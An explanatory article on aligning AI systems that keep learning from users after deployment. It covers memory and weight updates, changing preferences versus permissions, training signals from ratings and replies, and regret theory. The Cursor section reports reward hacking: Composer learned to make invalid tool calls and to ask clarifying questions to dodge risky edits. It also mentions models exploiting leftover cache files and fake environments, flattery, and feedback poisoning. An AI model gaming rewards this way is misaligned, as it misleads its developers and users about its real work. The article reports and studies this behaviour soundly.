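# Aligning systems that learn continually from users whose preferences and permissions change

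## How a deployed system learns from its users, and what can change

Most AI models stop learning before anyone uses them. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), tests the frozen model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in its essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, points out that freezing matters a great deal because it guarantees that users get the same model the testers examined.

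Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is released, so that past use changes its later behaviour. Examples include a chatbot that keeps notes on its user and a coding model that its developer retrains several times a day on what programmers do with its suggestions. Aligning such a system with its users means keeping its behaviour in line with what they want and what they have allowed. Both can change, because tastes shift and people withdraw permission for the system to act for them or use their data. A few users also give false feedback on purpose.

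### The learning loop

In this imaginary example, Marta has given a household shopping assistant access to her bank card, and every week it fills a basket on a supermarket's website and pays. Most of the technology is already on sale. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes, in an entry for 25 August, a feature that completes tasks on some websites that require the user to sign in, with a session that may stay signed in for later tasks. The assistant's provider learns from its customers in two ways. It keeps a file of notes on each household, and once a week it uses what all the households bought, returned and rated to retrain the single model that serves them.

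The learning runs in a loop:

1. The assistant proposes a basket. Marta takes out the chicken and approves the rest.
2. The provider's software turns what she did into a feedback signal, which means a reward or a training example. The chicken might get a minus and the lentils a plus.
3. An update follows. The assistant adds a line to Marta's notes, or the provider adjusts the model's weights, or both.
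4. The provider tests the changed system against the old one.
5. If the results are good enough, the provider releases it.
6. Marta gets her next basket from the changed system, and her response to that basket starts the loop again.

The feedback loop makes this harder than running the same survey every week. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, stress that a learning system's earlier outputs can affect the inputs it later receives. If an assistant stops offering Marta chicken, her recent purchases will soon include none, even if she would have chosen it from a full selection.

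Not every system goes through all six steps. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, tests and releases new weights learned from live use in a cycle of about five hours. Stored notes usually take effect without being tested. A provider can test how its system writes notes, but the note it writes about Marta tonight will shape tomorrow's basket without being checked first.

### Conversation, store and weights

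A deployed system can keep what it learns from past use in the conversation, in a store or in its weights, and Pacchiardi and colleagues base their levels of continual learning on this distinction. In-context learning lasts for one session. If Marta writes "no chicken today", the assistant complies, but the next session starts without the remark. In storage-based learning, also called memory-based learning, the assistant writes "vegetarian" to a file that later sessions can read, without changing the weights. In parameter-based learning, experience after release changes the system's own parameters. These are usually the model's weights, so this is also called weight-based learning.

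Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the system after turn $t$ of session $s$ by an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which contains whatever remains from past use, such as earlier messages, stored memories and changed weights. The system samples its response to an input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on $x$. In a learning system the state changes with use, so the same request can produce a different distribution of responses a month later or on another user's account.

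Researchers disagree about how much the term "continual learning" should cover. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay reserves it for changes to the weights, because anyone can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That difference is important, but memory should still count, since a stale note in a file can put the wrong food in Marta's basket just as easily as a stale weight can. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also counts changes to memory, skills and protocols alongside changes to parameters.

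A second dispute is whether slow updates count as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a developer releases from time to time, because those lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. But a developer that trains its next version on six months of user feedback is running the same loop more slowly. Either way, training on Marta's data or a dishonest seller's praise can change the weights.

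Memory is the part of deployed systems that has changed fastest. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, in April 2024 ChatGPT wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later the company added "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from past chats without being asked. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the release of a much improved version on 4 June 2026. Users once mostly knew what the system had recorded because they had asked it to, but now they have to look it up in a summary that OpenAI lets them read and correct.

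### How feedback changes the weights

Weight-based learning needs an objective, such as a reward, which is a number that scores an action, say 1 for a basket that Marta keeps and 0 for one that she empties. In reinforcement learning, the model serves as the policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action. The model tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with better-than-expected rewards become more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, but the algorithm optimizes the reward as written and doesn't account for anything the reward leaves out.

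Nobody can easily write down a reward for a good letter or a good dinner plan, so developers derive one from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to score well on those predictions. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training then maximises

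$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

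Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs neither a reward model nor pairs. It can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which suits deployed products, where a user normally sees only one.

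Most chatbots do not update their weights during a chat. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did a good job does not change its weights. The article calls this a good thing given current limitations, because bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback.

Continual training also risks catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores old and new skills in the same weights, so training on something new can overwrite what the network could do before. The Oxford Martin essay adds that the effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests are stored in those same weights, with nothing to protect them. A weekly update on grocery data could in principle weaken behaviour unrelated to groceries. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, describes one remedy, in which an optimised context absorbs the details of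 a task while the weights change slowly. The resulting models forgot less than models trained by reinforcement learning alone and stayed closer to the base model, with up to 70% less Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### One user or all of them

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how much updating a model's weights adds once the model can draw on stored experience. A model with nine billion parameters was given 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and was scored on its first attempts at each task, before it could learn from them. With no learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Replaying its earlier attempts in the context, with frozen weights, raised that to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning to the replay raised it to 51.6%.

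In these experiments, then, stored experience accounted for most of the improvement. But automatic graders supplied the feedback, each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks, and no users with their own preferences took part. Agents that could replay old attempts also often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, and the added reinforcement learning helped restore those checks. A shopping assistant that skipped similar checks would reorder last month's basket without asking whether anything had changed.

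Whom an update affects matters as much as where it is stored. A per-user update changes the system for one person, while a shared update uses what the system learned from some users to change it for everyone. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage-based and parameter-based learning can be per-user or shared, which gives four combinations.

| | Per-user update | Shared update |
|---|---|---|
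| Store | Notes on one person, as in ChatGPT's memory. In wide use. | A file of lessons that every copy of an agent reads. Practical now, mostly inside organisations. |
| Weights | An adapter for each user: a small set of added weights on top of a frozen base model. Mainly research. | New weights for all users, as at Cursor. Rare for language models as a continuous practice, common in the slow form of a new version every few months. |

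By contrast, recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, have long retrained shared models on their users' clicks. For language models, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives a plausible reason why the table is lopsided. Memories and revised instructions are comparatively easy to change, inspect and reverse, whereas continual weight updates raise problems of trust as well as tooling. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives another reason to start with memory: the feedback agents produce in their ordinary work is enough for them to learn from, even with frozen weights.

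Shared updates draw on thousands of households, which produce evidence faster than one does, and Marta benefits from what the assistant learned elsewhere. She is also affected by its mistakes, and her own data ends up in a model that she can't take with her or wipe.

### Four changes that look alike in a log

In spring, Marta becomes vegetarian. In summer, after an unexpected charge, she revokes the assistant's access to her bank card. In autumn, she tells the provider to stop using her data for training. Throughout the year, a seller of ready meals runs several hundred accounts that order, keep and praise its products, hoping the shared model will add them to more users' baskets.

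The provider's interaction log has a row for each product, showing whether the assistant offered it, whether the customer kept it, whether the payment went through and how the customer rated it. Marta's new diet appears there as a series of removed items. The revoked card appears as a series of unpaid baskets, which a poorly designed reward function would count as dislike of the food. Her objection to training doesn't change the rows, but the provider is no longer allowed to learn from them. The rows from the seller's campaign look like those of several hundred satisfied customers.

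Only the first of these is preference drift, a change over time in what a user wants, and the assistant should respond to it by revising its estimate. Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% probability that Marta has turned vegetarian, and assumes that a vegetarian removes chicken from the basket every week while a meat-eater does so one week in five. By Bayes' rule, one removal raises the probability to 21%, a second to 57%, a third to 87% and a fourth to 97%. The assistant can respond gradually, offering less chicken after the second week and none after the fourth. If Marta says "I'm vegetarian", as in one of OpenAI's examples, that is far stronger evidence, but it is still only evidence, since she may want ham for a visiting brother.

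Permission to act is a user's authorisation for the system to do something on her behalf, and it doesn't depend on how likely she is to approve of the result. If Marta has revoked the assistant's access to her card, a charge is unauthorised even if the assistant is 97% sure she would be happy with it and forty payments were approved before the revocation. The revocation also doesn't show that she has stopped liking lentils. The assistant should stop making payments at once but leave its estimate of her tastes unchanged.

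Permission to learn is a user's consent to, or failure to object to, the use of her data for training. Withdrawing it changes which data the provider may use, but is not evidence of what she likes. The provider must respect the withdrawal even if her data would make the system more accurate, and her data may be the most informative in the log.

The seller's accounts give false feedback to change what the system learns, which is called feedback poisoning. Nobody's preferences have changed, so the model shouldn't change either. This conflicts with the treatment of Marta's diet, because a system that responds quickly to a few weeks of new behaviour helps the seller as much as it helps her.

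The case for separating changes in preferences from changes in permissions is that the two are different kinds of things. A preference is a fact about a person, so a system can estimate it from indirect evidence and improve the estimate when it is partly wrong. A permission exists only once someone gives it and ends when they withdraw it, so the system needs a record of who allowed what, when and for how long. Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar distinction, though they write about evaluation rather than consent. They class permissions, along with tools and integrations, as features of the deployment, separate from the capabilities and tendencies that make up a system's behavioural profile.

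Permissions sometimes need interpreting, but that doesn't make them predictions. If Marta lets an assistant do "the weekly shop", it may well estimate whether she meant to include a birthday cake, and if the estimate is doubtful, it is sensible to ask her before paying. Silence can also seem to count as consent where data rules let a company train on anyone who doesn't object. It counts there because a rule and a notice gave it that meaning beforehand, and the company can record both.

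## Turning what users do into training signals

The model learns from feedback signals that the provider makes out of Marta's behaviour, not directly from what she wants. These signals come mostly from ratings, follow-up messages, work that the user keeps or undoes, and silence.

### What each signal shows and hides

Ratings are the easiest to convert, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can serve as a reward or, with KTO, directly as a training example. A rating shows whether the user was satisfied but not why. One star for a grocery basket could mean that the lentils cost too much or that the van came late. Asking for ratings also interrupts people. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, cites research on machine translation in which implicit signals from users were more useful than their star ratings.

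A user's follow-up message often explains their reaction to a response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS. They sorted the feedback into praise, rephrased requests, complaints with a correction, complaints without one, and requests for clarification. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. These categories are hard to recognise automatically. Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the right label out of six for only 49% of the messages.

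Praise turned out to be a poor reward. The requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found that users tend to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or persuade it to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it.

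Other messages aren't feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to personalise a frozen model from past chats, assumes only that users' interventions improve the next answer on average. In any one conversation, the user may be moving on to the next step or have changed their goal. This ambiguity is constant with coding agents because their users write back so often. In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts.

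When a programmer keeps an agent's code, that is stronger evidence of its quality than a compliment, because the programmer has to deal with any problems the code causes later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final commits, the versions that programmers save to a project's history. This evidence is imperfect, because people delete working code when their plans change and keep faulty code that nobody has tested yet.

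It also matters who changed the code, and when. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that humans made 87.7% of 2,070 later modifications to code written by agents. Agents made the rest, and nearly all of those were to code the same agent had written. One agent, Devin, tends to revise its own code soon after a project accepts it, so its self-revisions make up a larger share of the changes in a count that stops early. A reward that treated every changed or removed line as a rejection by the user would penalize such an agent for revising its own work.

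Silence is the hardest signal to interpret. If Marta never comments on a basket, she may be content, busy, or already shopping somewhere else. A provider that counts silence as approval will sometimes reward the basket that drove her away. If it ignores silence, it learns only from customers who stayed and commented.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor uses such signals at scale to train its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Developers usually train coding models in simulated copies of a programmer's working environment. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing it is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said the model can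 also sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then it tries tricks to get a better reward.

In the live version, software in the editor translates what programmers do into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from use of the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. It distils these tokens into rewards and uses them to adjust all the weights. Because the new checkpoint could be worse in some unexpected way, Cursor runs several tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the checkpoint only if they show no significant regressions. The whole process fits into the five-hour cycle.

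Speed matters here because of how reinforcement learning uses data. A basic update moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to request $x$. The average runs over responses that the current model $\pi$ would give. If an older model produced the data, the average covers mistakes that the current model may no longer make and misses its new ones. Data from the current model is called "on-policy", and the short cycle keeps Cursor's data fully or almost fully on-policy. Stale data would also make it easier to push a behaviour too far. If complaints about a chatty checkpoint kept arriving after the model had become terse, for example, training would go on making it terser.

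Training on live requests has problems that simulation avoids. In a simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the good attempts with the bad ones. A real request gives only one attempt, so a good result may only mean that the task was easy, and Cursor needs large batches to detect progress in the noisy results. Real users also receive the bad attempts. Cassano describes it as a paradox that a model has to be good before its users can improve it, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

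Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time (latency) fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and the post gives no base rates or margins of error. The latency figure is the easiest to trust because it doesn't depend on interpreting anyone's behaviour. The figure for persistent edits is close to what the training optimised, since part of the reward comes from the model's edits.

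### Two ways around a bad reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer never received a negative reward for them and learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. One plausible mechanism is that each failed attempt with valid calls made such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, this would have made other responses more likely, including invalid calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

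The other failure was subtler, because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Composer learned to ask them to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose that a kept edit scores 1, a reverted edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. (These numbers are invented, as Cassano declined to discuss the real reward.) An edit with probability $p$ of surviving scores $2p-1$ on average, so asking a question scores better whenever $p$ is below one half. That is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but a question still scores 0 when the request is clear or the model has already asked several, so nothing pushes the model back towards editing. A shopping assistant with this reward could ask Marta to confirm her lentil order every week and never place it.

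The flaw would have made editing rates fall steeply if Cursor had not noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward function. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.4 for each question would be enough to make the model edit whenever $p$ is above 0.3. If a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of its remaining edits will survive, so a rise in persisting edits in the A/B test is an improvement only if the model still makes about as many edits.

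Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, where the model can exploit any weakness in the production system. But they argue that it is also harder for the model to hack the reward unnoticed. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

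That last step assumes that the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either of Cursor's cases. The cases also don't show users reporting the problems. Monitoring caught the problem with clarifying questions, and the post doesn't explain how anyone noticed the broken tool calls. Monitoring also works in simulation. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described two workarounds a model found while training on synthetic tasks. It recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. The company's monitoring tools detected both.

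Still, the argument has some merit, because real use produces measurements that aren't part of the reward, such as how often people come back. A hack that annoys users should eventually affect these measurements. They are much worse at revealing hacks that users enjoy, such as the flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, or failures that users can't see.

### Learning from the words of a reply

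A reward of −1 shows that something was wrong with an answer, but most of the answer may have been fine. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026, listed at ICML), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use the user's reply to find the parts that went wrong. A language model can often give a better answer after reading the complaint, and their method relies on this.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method now runs the same model over its original answer twice, once with the original conversation and once with the objection added to the prompt. It doesn't need to write a new answer. It only compares how probable each token was with and without the objection:

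$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the user's reply, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the comma after YES had probability 0.6 originally and 0.05 once the objection is added to the model's input. Then $A_i=\log(0.05/0.6)\approx-2.5$, and training makes the comma much less likely. The probability of YES might go from 0.90 to 0.95, in which case $A_i\approx+0.05$ and training changes it little. In the full version, training moves the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens towards the revised one. This is self-distillation, in which the model's predictions with the reply in its input become training targets for the same model without the reply. After enough updates, the model should give the short answer before the user complains.

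Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a feedback-rich subset of WildChat. They also repeated the training for one model with a random sample of the same size. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the last column covers hard prompts, mostly maths and coding.

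| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |

The abstract's claim that training did not make other capabilities regress is slightly too strong, given the two declines in the last column. The gains do seem to come from the users' replies rather than from the logged answers, which older models wrote. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

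The method also handles messages that aren't feedback. When a user who had asked for a work email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the training signal was close to zero throughout. But the method needs a follow-up message, so the researchers couldn't use about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, which contained only one request and one answer. They also warn that the method can't distinguish honest replies from adversarial ones.

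Cursor has already used a version of this idea to train a commercial model, Composer 2.5. It inserted short hints at points where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools after a call to a tool that didn't exist. It then trained the model to bring its probabilities closer to those it gave with the hint. Cursor supplied the hints itself, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues used whatever the user wrote next.

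A user's reply can be relevant feedback on a response but not apply to other users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They used a model to judge which pieces of critical feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. Training a shared model on the rest as well would lead it to apply individual users' preferences to everyone, such as by leaving cheese out of recipes for people who didn't ask for vegan food.

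In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each feedback message into parts and sort them by how they relate to the original request. A "Fix" is a requirement that every valid answer must meet, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" narrows the choice among answers that were already valid, such as a request for an analogy from the kitchen. A "Null" gives no reliable direction for improvement. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of real users' messages as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. One adapter learns the Fixes as default behaviour, and another learns when a Spec-like refinement suits the request. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, using a single adapter for both lowered one model's average score from 53.2 to 51.1. This supports keeping them separate, although the complete method gained only about one percentage point on held-out requests from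 real users.

Researchers disagree about how useful follow-ups are. Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers that a stronger model had rewritten to address users' complaints, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback works, but that the AI judges used to measure progress fail to detect the improvement. In their test on real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint 70% of the time without seeing it and 89% of the time after seeing it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Among the cases where the large model had needed the feedback to fix the problem, the judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time.

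The evidence for that last figure is weaker than it looks. On real conversations, human annotators agreed poorly with the automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and there the AI judge still preferred the repaired answer only 55% of the time. So the judge probably does often fail to prefer answers that fix the problem. A provider that uses such a judge to decide whether to release an update may therefore reject a model that has fixed exactly what users complained about.

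### Polite users and hidden failures

Most of this research trains a model once or a few times and then tests it. Kongsilp (November 2026) studies a small model that learns from its users every night for weeks or months. The experiments cover 127 simulated "lives" of 14 days to a year. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters spends each day on 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a simulated user asks for a product and reacts to what the model buys. At night, a "judge" picks the attempts worth learning from, and an adapter trains on those. Progress is measured with an exam on 50 separate shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

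Kongsilp compared five judges:

| Judge | How it picks the lessons | Mean exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Uses the true result of each attempt | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Uses the reaction the simulated user chose to give, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self | The model reviews its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Both | The model reviews its own attempt and sees the user's words | 23.1 |
| Feedback sense | A separate frozen model reads the user's reaction | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 for three successive versions |

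A model that didn't learn at all scored 14.2. The models that judged themselves reached 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, then lost most of what they had gained. A longer run of the "both" condition never recovered, and after a year its average was 5, against 61 for the oracle. Some of that gap may arise because, with every judge except the oracle, the model could retry failed purchases and learn from the retries.

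The feedback sense avoids self-grading, but it has to interpret users' reactions correctly. In the first version, the user reacted plainly to the result. For the second, Kongsilp introduced users who behave more like real ones: they reply vaguely, complain and give up politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a lesson. In three of the five lives, the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Scores in those lives fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two lives reached 55 and 57.

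The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also lowered the share of plain acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%. Four of the five lives were between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after a single polite give-up. The other four took in only about two lessons a day and slowly declined, ending between 9 and 22 on day 60. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined, since few of their lessons were failures.

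Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know the result. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which success depends on changes to a database that the customer never sees. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer sincerely thanked it. The feedback sense read such thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved fell from 23% to 4%. The thanks don't explain the whole decline, since models that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, and the models got worse at the other tasks.

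Marta is in the same position as that customer for much of what her assistant does. She can see the chicken in her basket, but she may not know that the same lentils cost less under another label, so she might approve the basket and thank the assistant. Likewise, a programmer may keep an edit for months because nobody has noticed the security hole in it.

Across 97 of the 14-day shopping lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score worse on the final exam (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night allows a cleaner comparison, since every life starts at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used the feedback sense on the shopping tasks, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those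 ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

These results come from very small models and simulated users. Larger models may judge their own work better. Kongsilp also designed the shopping users and put an example almost identical to the loafers reaction in the labelling guide for the third feedback sense, so that sense's success on those users is less surprising. The shopping models learned little beyond completing a purchase, which they did on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks with the oracle. A bad lesson might do less damage to a broader skill in a larger model. But real feedback may be harder to use than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones, though the two figures come from different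 datasets.

Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result, and suggests that future systems learn from later actions such as returns and cancellations. These actions can reveal failures that nobody could see at the time, but they arrive late. Cursor, by contrast, wants fresh data and currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If Marta returns a faulty kettle after two weeks, a provider that updates its model every five hours could have released more than sixty new versions since the one that chose the kettle.

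## Keeping up with preferences that change over time

Feedback that was accurate when a user gave it can become misleading later. Marta bought chicken for two years before becoming vegetarian, so her older chicken purchases will outnumber her vegetarian ones for a long time. The assistant has to decide how quickly recent behaviour should outweigh older behaviour. It may cause some preference drift itself, since it chooses what she sees, but the simplest case is drift with an outside cause, such as a new diet, job or baby.

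### Regret against a moving target

Online learning theory studies learners that make one decision after another and see results as they go. It judges them by regret, the loss a learner suffers beyond that of a comparison strategy. In round $t$ the learner chooses an action $x_t$ and suffers a loss $f_t(x_t)$. Static regret compares it with the best single action for the whole period:

$$R_{\text{static}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

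Dynamic regret compares it with a sequence of actions $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that can change every round:

$$R_{\text{dynamic}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t)$$

Most researchers let $u_t$ be the best action for round $t$. In *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) warn that this choice is unsuitable when nothing is really changing, because random noise makes a different action look best each round.

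A learner can do well on static regret and badly on dynamic regret. Suppose Marta approves a meat dish with probability 0.8 for 50 dinners and 0.3 for the next 50, while lentil dishes stay at 0.5. An assistant that always offers meat can expect 40 + 15 = 55 approvals. Always offering lentils would get 50, so no fixed choice beats meat and the assistant's static regret is zero. But switching to lentils halfway would get 65. The assistant's dynamic regret is therefore 10, all of it from dinners after Marta's preferences changed, and it doubles if both halves are twice as long.

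Static regret "incentivizes static behavior", according to *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2022). Another remedy is to measure adaptive regret, which is the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. This exposes the problem too, because lentils beat meat by 25 approvals to 15 in the last 50 dinners alone. In *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020) designed algorithms that keep both dynamic and adaptive regret low.

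Being very good with stable users can make a learner worse with changing ones. This is clearest in a bandit problem, where the learner picks one of $K$ options each round and sees only that option's reward. Marta's assistant, for example, never finds out how she would have liked the dish it didn't offer. When rewards are stable, the best algorithms have regret that grows only as $\log T$, because they try the apparently worse options more and more rarely. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that the regret of any such algorithm is at least of order $T/\log T$ once rewards can change abruptly. If Marta comes to love a dish she used to reject, an assistant that has almost stopped offering it will take a very long time to find out.

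### The price of drift

How much regret is unavoidable depends on how much the user changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced the variation budget $V_T$, a cap on the total change over the period. In a bandit problem where option $k$ has expected reward $\mu_t^k$ in round $t$, the condition is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\big|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\big|\le V_T$$

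Marta's fall from 0.8 to 0.3 uses 0.5 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, showed that the lowest dynamic regret anyone can guarantee is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in $K$. For a fixed number of options, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

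1. Divide the rounds into batches of length $\Delta$. In each batch, make one randomly chosen option better than the others by about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$.
2. An advantage that small is lost in the noise for most of the batch. The learner loses about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total.
3. There are $T/\Delta$ batches, so the changes between them add up to about $T/\Delta^{3/2}$. Setting this equal to $V_T$ gives $\Delta=(T/V_T)^{2/3}$.
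4. With that batch length, the total loss is $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

An algorithm that regularly discards everything it has learned comes close to this limit. With two options, 1,000 rounds and a budget of 0.5, the recommended interval between resets is about 180 rounds, falling to about 40 if the budget is ten times larger.

The table compares rates of regret with and without drift. In the convex problems, the learner adjusts a set of numbers, such as weights, and each round's loss is a bowl-shaped function of them. "Strongly convex" means the bowl is curved everywhere, which makes its lowest point easier to find.

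| Problem | Stable | Drifting | Measure of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, any pattern of change | $\sqrt{T}$ | $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Variation budget $V_T$ |
| Bandit, abrupt changes | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{LT}$ | Number of stable periods $L$ |
| Convex, noisy gradients | $\sqrt{T}$ | $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Variation budget $V_T$ |
| Strongly convex, noisy gradients | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{V_TT}$ | Variation budget $V_T$ |
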